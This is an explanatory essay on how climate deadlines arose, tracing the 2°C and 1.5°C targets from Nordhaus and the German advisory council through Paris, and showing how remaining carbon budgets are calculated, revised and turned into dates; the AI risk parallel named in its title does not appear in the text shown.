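# Carbon budgets, the 1.5°C target and tipping points as climate deadlines, and what they teach about deadlines in AI risk

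## How "dangerous" warming became a temperature limit

A climate deadline is a claim that people have only until a certain date, or only a certain amount of further emissions, to prevent dangerous global warming. The best-known example is the "12 years" that newspapers took from a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Deadline framing presents a problem as a race to act before a date passes or a quantity runs out. Some people who warn about advanced artificial intelligence use it too. The climate version is decades older, and it is documented well enough to trace most of the numbers to their sources.

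*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes how the idea of dangerous warming led to a temperature limit, then a carbon budget, then a date. In 1992, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Scientists and politicians came to express this danger as a limit on global temperature. Climate researchers then found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to the total CO2 that people have emitted, so they could convert the limit into a remaining carbon budget. This budget is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit, from a stated date, while keeping a stated chance of staying under the limit. Dividing it by annual emissions gives the number of years until it runs out at that rate, and therefore a date.

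Asayama and colleagues think the last step was a mistake, but their account of the steps holds even if one disagrees. Each step makes a vague idea more usable, but it also requires a choice that the final number doesn't show. Someone who hears only "12 years" doesn't learn who chose 1.5°C, or that the IPCC's own range was 12 to 34 years.

### Three things that "deadline" can mean

An agreed limit, such as 1.5°C of warming, is a line that people set by negotiation. Nature need not change abruptly at that point. A world at 1.51°C may be only slightly worse off than one at 1.49°C, but the limit can still be worth having, as a speed limit is.

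A physical threshold is a level of warming, or of forcing (the push that greenhouse gases and other factors give to the planet's energy balance), at which a system itself starts to behave differently. The Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, may have a threshold of warming beyond which it could shut down. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, cite a review that placed this threshold between 1.4°C and 8.0°C, with low confidence. They add that in some climate models the circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions, so there may be no single threshold temperature. They also object that tipping-point language leads people to mistake agreed temperatures for properties of the climate system.

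A decision window is the period in which feasible action can still bring about a given outcome. In 1995 the German government's scientific advisers calculated that global emissions could keep growing for about 25 years, after which staying within the advisers' limit would require cuts too fast for any technology they could imagine. That kind of deadline depends as much on how quickly societies can replace their power plants and vehicles as on how the atmosphere responds.

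People often use one word for all three, though the three can fall at very different times. It can become too late to meet an agreed limit years before the temperature reaches it. A physical threshold can lie above or below the limit, and may be far from it.

Human-induced warming is the part of global warming since 1850–1900 that people have caused, excluding natural year-to-year swings. Net zero CO2 means that removals of CO2 balance emissions. CO2-driven warming then roughly stops, because the oceans and land keep absorbing CO2, and the resulting cooling roughly offsets the warming that continues as the deep ocean slowly catches up. Overshoot means exceeding a warming limit for a time and later returning below it. Asayama and colleagues use a countdown clock to show how these fit together. Cutting emissions slows the clock, net zero CO2 stops it, and removing more CO2 than people emit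 turns it back. If overshoot is acceptable, the clock has two possible end dates, when the temperature first crosses the limit and when it has to be back below it. Tractability is how much of a problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve.

### Where 2°C came from

William Nordhaus, an American economist then working with a research institute in Austria, seems to have been the first person to propose a number. In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?*, Nordhaus (1975) knew of no earlier attempt to suggest a reasonable standard for CO2. He started from the view that people should keep the climate within its normal long-term range. Global temperature had varied by around 5°C either way between climatic regimes, and the present was already near the warm end, so a rise of more than 2 or 3°C would make the planet warmer than at any time in the last several hundred thousand years. Studies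 of the time estimated that doubling CO2 would cause between 0.6 and 2.4°C of warming, so a doubling looked like a tolerable ceiling.

Retellings often omit that Nordhaus measured warming from the temperature of the 1970s, not from the pre-industrial level, and that his model set a ceiling on the concentration of CO2, with temperature only as the reason for it. He admitted that little supported either number. He called his way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory" and the standards themselves "rough guesses", and he was not certain that even the direction of the desirable change was right.

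Nordhaus also used an energy model to find the cheapest way to stay within the ceiling. The cheapest path did not depart from business as usual until the 25-year period centred on 2020, which he thought left "a comfortable amount of time" for research and planning. This result depended partly on his assumptions. He discounted future goods at 10 per cent a year, which makes late costs look small. He also acknowledged that his model ignored existing equipment and that a crash effort to leave fossil fuels would in practice take about 25 years.

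By 1979 he had settled on 2°C, according to Oppenheimer and Petsonk's *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a history of the climate convention's central aim. He now compared it with the highest sustained temperature of the Holocene, the warm period since the last ice age. The period he used for comparison had shrunk from hundreds of thousands of years to about ten thousand, but the limit had hardly changed, which suggests that 2°C was a convenient round number that several arguments could roughly support. *History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) likewise traces the target to rules of thumb that scientists and economists developed from the 1970s onwards.

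Climate proposals in the 1980s differed on what to limit. An international Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases first proposed limiting the rate of warming to 0.1°C per decade, because it expected forests and coastlines to cope much better with slow change than with fast change. It added a ceiling of one or two degrees of total warming after its experts had looked at more impacts, including those on coral reefs. A 1988 conference in Toronto called on industrial countries to cut their CO2 emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Oppenheimer and Petsonk class that as a different kind of target, based on what seemed politically and economically possible rather than on a judgement of how much warming is too much.

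The Dutch government took up the environmental approach and, at a 1989 ministerial conference in Noordwijk, proposed stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations at levels that would keep climate change within "tolerable limits". Most negotiators accepted this, but some wanted an assurance that economies would not suffer, and the conference added one. Article 2 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, contains the same compromise. The convention aims to stabilise concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", within a time frame that lets ecosystems adapt naturally, does not threaten food production and allows economic development to continue sustainably.

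Article 2 contains no numerical limit. Scientists could say what was likely to happen to reefs or harvests at a given level of warming, but governments had to decide how much of that counted as dangerous. Oppenheimer and Petsonk expected any legal definition to come out of diplomacy, but for a long time none did. In the early 2000s developing countries resisted discussing a definition because they feared that doing so would lead to caps on their emissions, and the United States called the discussion "premature".

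### A derivation, and its margins

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) had meanwhile supplied a numerical limit in *Scenario for the derivation of global CO2-reduction targets and implementation strategies* (1995), a statement prepared for the first conference of the convention's members in Berlin. Earlier studies had assumed an emissions path and calculated the resulting climate. The council instead began by deciding how much stress people and nature could bear, which it called a "tolerance window", and then calculated which emissions paths would stay inside it.

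The full German version, WBGU's *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), shows how the council calculated the limit. The council started with the range of global mean temperature in the recent geological past that had shaped today's environment, from 10.4°C in the last ice age to 16.1°C in the warm period before it. It widened this range by 0.5°C at each end, which put the upper limit at 16.6°C. The global mean at the time was 15.3°C, which left 1.3°C of further warming. The European Environment Agency's *Climate Change*, written about a year later, put the warming since the late nineteenth century at 0.3 to 0.6°C. Adding that to the 1.3°C gives 1.6 to 1.9°C, or about 2°C above the pre-industrial level.

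The past temperatures were an empirical matter, though an uncertain one, but the half degree of margin was a choice. Without it, the remaining room for warming would have been 0.8°C, and the limit would have been somewhere between 1.1 and 1.4°C above the pre-industrial level. The principle behind the window was also a choice. Today's ecosystems took shape within a certain temperature range, which is a good reason to be nervous about leaving it but does not show that any particular harm begins at its edge.

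The council also used economics to set a limit on the speed of warming. It judged that the world economy could bear costs of at most 5 per cent of world output. A doubling of CO2 by the end of the twenty-first century meant warming of about 0.2°C per decade, and most published estimates of its cost were only 1 to 2 per cent. Those estimates left out droughts, floods and storms, so the council assumed that the true cost would reach 5 per cent, and took 0.2°C per decade as the fastest tolerable rate. It was open about relying on this judgement, and called the whole exercise a "Gedankenexperiment", a thought experiment.

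The council's 1995 document already contained each step from danger to a temperature limit, a finite quantity of carbon and a date, more than two decades before the "12 years" deadline became widely known. The council found that staying inside the window meant limiting total future emissions to just under 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon, or possibly as much as 2,000 billion. (Later carbon budgets are far smaller.) Emissions therefore had to fall almost to zero over several centuries. If they kept growing as they were, the climate would reach the edge of the window in less than 30 years, and the world would then have to cut emissions by about 40 per cent within a few years. The council recommended starting after a transition of about five years and cutting emissions by roughly 1 per cent a year for more than 150 years.

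In June 1996 the European Union's environment ministers, including Germany's Angela Merkel, declared that global average temperatures "should not exceed" 2°C above the pre-industrial level. They were the first political body to formally support the limit, according to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees*. The ministers also said that CO2 concentrations below 550 parts per million should guide the world's efforts. That is about twice the pre-industrial level of 280, the same doubling Nordhaus used. The IPCC's best estimate is now that doubling CO2 would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, so a world that settled at 550 would probably go well past 2°C. Politicians kept the temperature limit and dropped the concentration figure. This had the advantage that when scientists revise their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to CO2, they have to change the carbon budget but not the limit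 itself.

In *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, Pielke Jr. traces the number in today's climate treaty to WBGU and asks why it should be 2°C and not 1, 2.5 or 3. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, because the council had a stated reason for staying near the range of past climates, and that reason would count much more heavily against 4°C than against 2°C. But nothing in the derivation singles out 2.0 over 1.7 or 2.3, so it is a mistake to treat the limit as a discovery about the climate.

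### Copenhagen, Cancún and the campaign for 1.5°C

The limit gained international backing at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009. A small group of leaders drafted the Copenhagen Accord, which recognised "the scientific view" that the rise in global temperature should stay below 2°C. This wording credited scientists with a decision that was not theirs to make. The IPCC had described the effects of different levels of warming but had never recommended a limit. The conference took note of the Accord but did not adopt it. A year later, in Cancún, the members of the UNFCCC formally adopted the 2°C limit, measured from pre-industrial levels, over Bolivia's objection.

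By then many governments regarded 2°C as too high. In 2009 the Alliance of Small Island States, a negotiating bloc that includes low-lying countries such as Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands, had called for warming well below 1.5°C, and campaigners used the slogan "1.5 to stay alive" in Copenhagen. Over a hundred countries came to support the lower figure. The case rested partly on physical evidence that seas keep rising for centuries after temperatures level off, and that coral reefs, which many islands depend on for food and protection from waves, suffer badly even below 2°C. It was also moral and political, because some small countries might lose their territory under a limit that large economies could accept, and measurement can't settle how much weight to give that. The islands did not get 1.5°C adopted in Copenhagen or Cancún, but they secured a commitment to review the limit and consider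 1.5°C.

The review ran from 2013 to 2015 and centred on the structured expert dialogue, a series of meetings in which government delegates questioned IPCC authors and other researchers face to face. The final report rejected the idea of 2°C as a guardrail up to which warming is safe. It recommended treating 2°C as an upper limit, a "defence line", with less warming preferable. It described the science on 1.5°C as less robust, but said governments should try to push the line as low as possible. That advice goes beyond describing impacts. The experts had found that harm increases with warming even below 2°C, but choosing a lower line also depends on how much one is willing to pay to avoid that harm.

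The Paris Agreement of December 2015 keeps both numbers. Article 2.1(a) sets the aim of holding the rise in average global temperature to "well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels" and "pursuing efforts to limit ..." above the same baseline. The article's reason for including the lower figure is that it "would significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change".

Under the Paris Agreement, countries are to hold warming well below 2°C but only to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C, a difference that made the text acceptable both to the islands and to large emitters. The stated reason for 1.5°C is that risks would be lower, with no claim that they rise abruptly beyond that point. Kopp and colleagues read the two goals similarly. They allow that worries about abrupt change arguably helped temperature targets win acceptance, but think the Paris figures rested largely on evidence of economic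 harm and on concerns such as protecting vulnerable people. Schellnhuber, who sat on the German council in 1995, defended the outcome with Rahmstorf and Winkelmann in *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris* (2016). They held that limiting warming to 1.5–2°C was possible, but only with transformational change across modern society.

In 2015, as Asayama and colleagues recall, 1.5°C seemed more of a rhetorical aspiration. Its standing rose after the IPCC's 2018 report, and governments gave it more prominence in their decisions at the climate conferences in Glasgow in 2021 and Dubai in 2023. The International Court of Justice drew on those decisions in a July 2025 advisory opinion on the obligations of states, which the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The court concluded that 1.5°C is the "primary temperature goal" agreed by the parties to the Paris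 Agreement. It also found that countries have limited discretion over their national climate plans, which together must be capable of achieving that goal. An advisory opinion does not bind states the way a judgment in a case between them does, but national courts and negotiators can rely on it. 1.5°C now has considerably more legal weight than it had in 2015, but it is still a limit that governments agreed on, with science as part of the background to their agreement.

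### What counts as exceeding 1.5°C

The World Meteorological Organization estimates that the global average temperature in 2024 was about 1.55°C above the 1850–1900 level, making it the first calendar year above 1.5°C. This did not exceed the Paris limit as it is usually interpreted. Article 2 does not specify a period for measuring temperature or define "pre-industrial", but scientists and negotiators take it to refer to long-term warming. Single years differ from the trend by a tenth of a degree or two, largely because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raised temperatures in 2023 and 2024. A limit on single years could therefore be exceeded in a hot year and met again in the next cool one without any change in human influence.

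The IPCC therefore works with 20-year averages and dates the crossing of a warming level to the middle of the first 20-year period whose average exceeds it. This filters out the noise, but nobody can calculate the average until about ten years after the midpoint. Two German scientific societies warn in the *Joint Call of the Deutsche Meteorologische Gesellschaft and the Deutsche Physikalische Gesellschaft* that warming may already have passed the Paris limit, and that this can be confirmed only in retrospect, too late for countermeasures.

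Estimates of human-induced warming avoid much of the delay because they separate the human contribution from natural swings without waiting for future years. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts human-induced warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and its 2016–2025 average at 1.24°C, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C for the average. The average is lower mostly because it describes the middle of the decade, and human-induced warming has been rising by 0.27°C per decade. That is nearly three times the rate that the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases once proposed as tolerable. On the central estimate, warming in 2025 was 0.13°C below the agreed limit of 1.5°C. At the recent rate, it would reach the limit in about five years, which helps to explain the declarations of 2026 that the world will exceed it.

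## How a carbon budget is calculated, and how far it can shift

The warming that CO2 causes depends almost entirely on how much CO2 people have emitted in total, and hardly at all on when they emitted it. Three research groups reported this finding, the basis of carbon budgets, in *Nature* in 2009. Allen and colleagues, in *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne*, calculated that emitting a trillion tonnes of carbon, about half of which had already been emitted, would most likely cause peak CO2-induced warming of 2°C, with a range of 1.3 to 3.9°C. Matthews and colleagues, in *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*, estimated the warming at 1.0 to 2.1°C per trillion tonnes of carbon and found that this ratio stayed much the same at different concentrations of CO2. Meinshausen and colleagues, in *Greenhouse-gas emission targets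 for limiting global warming to 2°C*, estimated that the chance of exceeding 2°C would be 25 per cent if people emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2000 and 2049, and 50 per cent if they emitted 1,440 billion tonnes.

Carbon budgets can be given in tonnes of carbon or tonnes of CO2, and the two are easy to confuse. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.66 tonnes of CO2, so a trillion tonnes of carbon is about 3,660 billion tonnes of CO2. The German advisers' 1995 total of 1,600 billion tonnes was also in carbon. Recent budgets are nearly always in CO2, as are all the figures below.

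Researchers call the ratio the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE, and usually state it as the warming caused per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a best estimate of 0.45°C and a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. In 2009, Matthews and colleagues gave a range equivalent to 0.27 to 0.57°C. Estimates of TCRE have therefore been fairly stable, and the large revisions to carbon budgets since 2013 have mostly come from other inputs.

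### Why the total matters and the timing hardly does

This proportionality is surprising because the heat-trapping effect of CO2 rises with the logarithm of its concentration in the air, so each addition has less effect than the one before. An increase from 380 to 480 parts per million adds about a quarter less to this effect than an increase from 280 to 380.

A second effect works in the opposite direction. The ocean and land absorb a smaller share of the CO2 people emit as emissions add up. Seawater takes up CO2 through a chemical reaction that uses up carbonate, so its capacity to take up more declines. Warmer water also holds less dissolved gas, and warmer soils release more carbon. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein and colleagues, 2026), an annual accounting of where the world's CO2 comes from and where it goes, estimates that half of the emissions of 2015–2024 stayed in the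 air, while the ocean took up 29 per cent and the land 21 per cent. It also estimates that climate change and climate variability made the land's uptake over that decade 25 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been, and the ocean's about 7 per cent smaller. The growing share of emissions that stays in the air roughly cancels the first effect, which is that each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat.

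Warming depends little on when the CO2 was emitted, because continued absorption of CO2 offsets the slow warming of the deep ocean. The same balance makes CO2-driven warming roughly stop at net zero. In most climate models, the temperature gets close to its peak within about a decade of a single large release of CO2 and then stays roughly level. A tonne emitted in 1970 therefore contributes about as much to today's warming as a tonne emitted in 2010.

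Unlike CO2, most methane breaks down within a decade or so, and its warming effect therefore depends mainly on how much people are emitting at the time. Adding it to a running total of CO2 would distort one or the other, so researchers have to account for it separately when they calculate a CO2 budget.

### The calculation

The IPCC's 2021 report used a method that Rogelj and colleagues had set out in *Estimating and tracking the remaining carbon budget for stringent climate targets* (2019), and Forster and colleagues use it for their annual updates. In words, the formula is:

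Remaining budget = (temperature limit − warming to date − future non-CO2 warming − zero emissions commitment) ÷ TCRE − missing feedbacks − emissions since the date of the warming estimate

Apart from the limit itself and a record of recent emissions, it needs five inputs:

- Warming to date is human-induced warming averaged over the latest ten years.
- Future non-CO2 warming is what methane, nitrous oxide, aerosols and other pollutants will add between now and the time of net zero CO2.
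- The zero emissions commitment is any warming or cooling still to come from past CO2 once emissions have stopped. The central estimate is zero, for the reason given above, but models disagree. In a comparison of 18 of them, MacDougall and colleagues (2020) found anything from 0.36°C of cooling to 0.29°C of warming fifty years after emissions stopped.
- TCRE converts the remaining degrees into tonnes.
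- Missing feedbacks are processes that the other inputs leave out, such as thawing permafrost that releases carbon of its own.

In their June 2026 update, Forster and colleagues put warming to date at 1.24°C and future non-CO2 warming at 0.10°C. Subtracting both from 1.5°C leaves 0.16°C for future CO2 emissions. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, that allows about 360 billion tonnes. The 1.24°C is an average for 2016–2025, so this budget counts emissions from the middle of that decade. People emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025, and Forster and colleagues subtract another 7 billion for feedbacks. Their published budget is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, for a 50 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C.

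Doing the sum by hand gives 136 billion tonnes rather than 130. The difference probably comes from rounding, because a change of just 0.005°C in the warming estimate shifts the budget by 11 billion tonnes.

At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, a budget of 130 billion tonnes would last a little over three years, until early 2029. Forster and colleagues expect human-induced warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030. The dates can differ because the budget allows for warming from other pollutants, which may not have occurred by the time the CO2 allowance runs out. The budget also leaves open whether past CO2 will cause further warming or cooling. A countdown clock based on the budget can therefore reach zero before warming reaches 1.5°C.

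### How small errors become large shifts

The budget is calculated from 0.16°C, the difference between two much larger numbers. Changing the estimate of warming to date by 0.1°C changes the budget by about 220 billion tonnes, more than all that remains. An error of that size is well within the likely range of 1.0 to 1.5°C that Forster and colleagues give. If warming to date were 1.0°C and the other inputs stayed the same, the formula would give about 670 billion tonnes, or 16 years at current emissions. At 1.5°C it would give about minus 440 billion tonnes, which would mean people had used up the budget years ago. Both ends of the range are less likely than the middle, and in practice a change in one input would come with changes in others.

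The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C put human-induced warming in 2017 at about 1.0°C. Forster and colleagues later repeated the estimate for the same year with more recent data and methods, and got a figure about 0.1°C higher. If the 2018 report had used that estimate, its carbon budget would have been about 220 billion tonnes smaller.

Forster and colleagues' "50 per cent" also covers only the uncertainty in TCRE. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), which presents the same results, lists 30 billion tonnes for an 83 per cent chance and projects that emissions will exhaust it during 2026. Replacing 0.45 in the sum with 0.63, the top of the IPCC's likely range for TCRE, gives nearly the same budget. So the deadline falls in 2026 for an 83 per cent chance and in 2029 for a 50 per cent chance, and both dates depend on the other inputs being right.

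The IPCC's 2021 report listed the other uncertainties separately. Uncertainty in historical warming could move the budget by 550 billion tonnes either way, the zero emissions commitment by 420 billion, and the climate's response to non-CO2 pollutants by 220 billion. These were already comparable to the 2021 budget of 500 billion tonnes, and each is larger than the 130 billion left. Forster and colleagues report that including these wider uncertainties makes the budgets for a high chance of staying under low temperature limits negative. A negative budget means that past emissions have committed the world to passing the limit, and that people could return below it only by removing CO2.

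Uncertainty in recorded emissions shifts the budget far less. The IPCC allowed 20 billion tonnes for errors in recent emissions, and revisions from year to year are smaller still. Friedlingstein and colleagues estimated 42.2 billion tonnes for 2025. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), co-written by Pierre Friedlingstein, now puts the figure at 42.8 billion. It explains that estimates of past fossil emissions have risen by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, mostly because new research suggests that cement slowly reabsorbs less CO2 than people had thought.

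Some of the uncertainty is about future policy rather than physics, because estimating future non-CO2 warming means assuming what people will do about farming, gas leaks and air pollution. Forster and colleagues use scenarios in which the world reaches net zero CO2 and, between 2020 and 2050, cuts methane by about half, nitrous oxide by about 20 per cent and sulphur dioxide by about 80 per cent. The budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, depending on how far people reduce these other pollutants. If the assumed cuts in methane and nitrous oxide don't happen, every budget in their paper is too large.

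Sulphur dioxide complicates this, because it forms aerosols that reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Greenhouse gases alone had caused more than 1.6°C of warming by 2025, on Forster and colleagues' central estimate, but the net cooling from aerosols and other human influences offset part of it. Burning cleaner fuel in power stations and ships saves lives, but it also reduces that cooling and so shrinks the CO2 budget. Cutting methane faster enlarges the budget, so a government could make room for more CO2 by fixing leaks in gas pipelines.

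Lamboll and colleagues (2023) examined these choices in *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets* and concluded that the non-CO2 contribution depends as much on projections of how society will develop as on uncertainty about the climate. They also pointed out that the budget for 1.5°C is so small that minor changes in the calculation change it by a large percentage.

The same method gives more stable estimates for higher limits. Friedlingstein and colleagues put the budget for a 50 per cent chance of staying below 2°C at 1,055 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, or about 25 years of emissions at the 2025 level. A shift of 200 billion tonnes changes that budget by about a fifth, but for 1.5°C it can be the difference between several more years of emissions and none. The method has not become worse since 2013, but the remaining 1.5°C budget is now smaller than the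 method's ordinary margin of error.

### How published budgets have changed

Published estimates of the budget have changed several times. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, released in 2013 and 2014, gave budgets based mainly on climate models. IPCC reports in 2018 and 2021 revised them, and Lamboll and colleagues revised them again in 2023. Two annual series now update the budget between IPCC reports. *Indicators of Global Climate Change*, by Forster and colleagues, comes out around June, and the *Global Carbon Budget*, by an international research network called the Global Carbon Project, comes out each November.

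Budgets starting in January 2018 and January 2026 can't be compared directly, because people emitted over 300 billion tonnes of CO2 in between. The last column below adjusts every estimate to January 2026 by subtracting approximate emissions since its start date, or by adding approximate emissions between January 2026 and its start date if it starts later. All figures are in billions of tonnes of CO2, for a 50 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C.

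| Estimate | Counted from the start of | Budget as published | Same estimate, moved to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC Fifth Assessment Report (2013–14) | 2011 | 550 | used up around 2024 |
| IPCC report on 1.5°C (2018) | 2018 | 580 | about 250 |
| IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (2021) | 2020 | 500 | about 250 |
| Lamboll and colleagues (2023) | 2023 | 250 | about 120 |
| *Indicators*, 2024 release | 2024 | 200 | about 120 |
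| *Indicators*, 2025 release | 2025 | 130 | about 90 |
| Forster and colleagues, 2026 release of *Indicators* | 2026 | 130 | 130 |
| *Global Carbon Budget 2023* | 2024 | 275 | about 190 |
| *Global Carbon Budget 2024* | 2025 | 235 | about 190 |
| *Global Carbon Budget 2025* | 2026 | 170 | 170 |
| *Global Carbon Budget 2026* | 2027 (inferred) | 150 | about 190 |

The "50 per cent" in the first row is a share of model runs rather than a judged probability. The probability and start date for the *Global Carbon Budget 2026* are inferences from earlier editions and from arithmetic explained below.

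The published column looks like a steady decline after 2018. The adjusted column shows two large changes in the estimates themselves, and otherwise fairly small movements. The first change was an increase. After allowing for emissions in between, the 2018 budget was about 300 billion tonnes larger than the earlier report's. The earlier report took its budgets from model simulations, which on average showed somewhat more warming than had actually occurred for the CO2 emitted so far. The 2018 report started from observed warming instead. At a TCRE of 0.45°C, 300 billion tonnes corresponds to only about 0.14°C of warming, but that was enough to double the remaining budget.

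The 2018 report contained a second figure, 770 billion tonnes, for the same date and the same 50 per cent chance. The two figures differ only in the definition of global temperature. The 580 billion figure is based on air temperature everywhere, while the 770 billion figure is based on the usual observational mix of air temperature over land and water temperature at sea, which has risen slightly less. The Paris Agreement does not specify which definition to use.

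The second large change, in 2023, reduced the budget. Forster and colleagues explain why their budget for 2026 is 370 billion tonnes smaller than the IPCC's for 2020. People emitted about 250 billion tonnes in between. Updated models of non-CO2 pollution removed about 100 billion more, because they gave a bigger role to aerosols, which cool the planet, so cleaning up the air leads to more warming. A newer set of scenarios removed about 10 billion, and higher estimates of recent warming removed a few tens of billions. Roughly two-thirds of the fall therefore came from emissions, and the rest came from better estimates of the budget.

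### Why two budgets hardly moved

In June 2025, *Indicators* put the remaining budget at 130 billion tonnes from the beginning of 2025, and news reports such as *Global carbon emissions on track to exhaust 1.5°C budget in three years* repeated the figure. A year later, *Indicators* again gave 130 billion tonnes, this time from the beginning of 2026, even though people had emitted another 42 billion tonnes in the meantime.

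Climate Change Tracker explains that estimated human-induced warming rose by less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. Its previous release, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024*, put human-induced warming at 1.36°C for 2024. An increase of 0.27°C per decade would have brought this to nearly 1.39°C for 2025, but the new estimate was 1.37°C. At a TCRE of 0.45, the shortfall of just under 0.02°C corresponds to almost 40 billion tonnes of emissions. This is only a rough check, since the budget formula uses the ten-year average rather than the single-year figure, but it shows how small a correction was needed.

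Part of that correction came from a new version of HadCRUT, one of the main records of global temperature, which slightly lowered the estimate of past warming. On the new estimate, the budget at the start of 2025 would have been about 170 billion tonnes instead of 130 billion. People emitted 42 billion tonnes that year, which brought the budget back to about 130 billion. A newspaper reader comparing the two announcements could not have seen this, and could reasonably have concluded that emissions no longer mattered or that the scientists were making it up.

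The *Global Carbon Budget* put the remaining carbon budget at 170 billion tonnes in its 2025 edition and 150 billion in its November 2026 edition, a fall of only 20 billion. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for the year. According to Carbon Brief, that would be a record, because peat fires and forest degradation in south-east Asia outweighed a small fall in fossil emissions.

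The 170 billion tonnes were counted from the start of 2026, for a 50 per cent chance. Carbon Brief's account of the new edition gives no start date or probability for the 150 billion, which it describes as less than four years of current emissions. Earlier editions counted from the January after publication. If the 2026 edition does the same, its budget starts in January 2027, and the underlying estimate must have risen by a little over 20 billion tonnes, offsetting about half of 2026's emissions. That increase is equivalent to 0.01°C of warming.

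The Global Carbon Project appears to average the IPCC's older estimate with the newest *Indicators* update, which would explain why its series runs higher than that of Forster and colleagues. Subtracting emissions up to the end of 2025 from the IPCC's 500 billion tonnes, which counts from 2020, leaves about 250 billion. Doing the same with the 130 billion that the *Indicators* team gave for the start of 2025 leaves 88 billion. The average is 169 billion, almost exactly what the *Global Carbon Budget 2025* reported. Repeating this with the 2026 *Indicators* figure, and carrying both estimates forward to January 2027, gives 147 billion, which rounds to 150. Stopping at January 2026 would give 190 billion, so the calculation supports the later start date. It would also mean that half of each announcement still rests on the IPCC's 2021 assessment. The averaging is an inference from the numbers,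 but it fits both editions closely.

In 2026, two respected teams using much the same evidence published different carbon budgets. Measured from the same date, one is 130 billion tonnes and the other is about 190 billion, a difference of about a year and a half of emissions. Neither team has made a mistake, since a gap of 60 billion tonnes corresponds to less than 0.03°C, which is far smaller than the uncertainty about how much the planet has already warmed.

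### What one more year of emissions does

All these uncertainties affect how much CO2 people can emit before reaching 1.5°C, but they have much less effect on estimates of how much warming another year of emissions will cause. That warming is the year's emissions multiplied by TCRE. Emitting 42 billion tonnes at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes causes about 0.019°C of warming. Friedlingstein and colleagues use 0.1°C for about every 180 billion tonnes, which gives 0.023°C. This is slightly higher, probably because their rule allows for some of the other pollutants that accompany CO2. Either way, a year of emissions at the current rate adds about 0.02°C. Human-induced warming has been rising a little faster than that, by 0.027°C a year, because methane and other gases are also increasing and the cooling from aerosols has been shrinking.

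The temperature limit appears in the budget formula only as the number from which everything else is subtracted. Raising it from 1.5°C to 1.6°C adds about 220 billion tonnes to the budget but doesn't change how much warming each tonne causes. A budget can be calculated because warming is proportional to total emissions. If the effect of a tonne depended heavily on when people emitted it, no single total would correspond to 1.5°C. Proportionality also means that the last tonne inside the budget and the first tonne outside it cause the same amount of warming.

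If people emit the whole 130 billion tonnes and then as much again before reaching net zero, the central estimate is that the world would end up about 0.06°C warmer than if they had stopped when the budget ran out. Halving one year's emissions avoids about 0.01°C of warming, whether that year is 2027, when some of the June 2026 budget would remain, or 2032, when at current rates it would be gone. The harm done by an extra 0.01°C may depend on how warm the world already is, but the budget doesn't measure harm.

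## How budgets became dates: "12 years" and other climate deadlines

There are two usual ways to work out a date for 1.5°C. One divides the remaining carbon budget by annual emissions. The other divides the warming left before the limit by the current rate of warming.

*Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018), the summary for governments of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C, gives the inputs for both. Its budgets, from the start of 2018, were 420 billion tonnes of CO2 for a 66 per cent chance of staying below the limit and 580 billion for a 50 per cent chance. People were emitting 42 billion tonnes a year, so the first budget would last 10 years, until about the start of 2028, and the second nearly 14 years, until late 2031. The report's larger budget for a 50 per cent chance, 770 billion tonnes using the other definition of global temperature, would last until 2036.

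The second method starts from about 1.0°C of human-induced warming in 2017, rising by 0.2°C per decade. At that rate, the remaining 0.5°C would take 25 years, so warming would reach 1.5°C in the early 2040s. After allowing for uncertainty, the IPCC gave a likely range of 2030 to 2052. A reader using correct arithmetic could therefore get almost any year from 2028 to 2052 from the same report.

### What the division assumes

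Both sums assume that emissions stay constant, just as a car's estimate of its remaining range assumes that the driver keeps driving in the same way. If emissions had grown by 2 per cent a year from 2018, 580 billion tonnes would have lasted about 12 years. If they had fallen in a straight line to zero, they would have averaged 21 billion tonnes a year instead of 42 billion, and the budget would have lasted nearly 28 years, until emissions stopped.

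Cuts also have to start before the date when the budget runs out, because emissions that stayed unchanged until late 2031 would then have to end overnight. Suppose the fastest feasible phase-out takes 20 years in a straight line. It would use 420 billion tonnes, leaving 160 billion of the 580 billion to emit before the cuts begin, which is less than four years of unchanged emissions. The cuts would have had to start in late 2021, ten years before the 2031 date.

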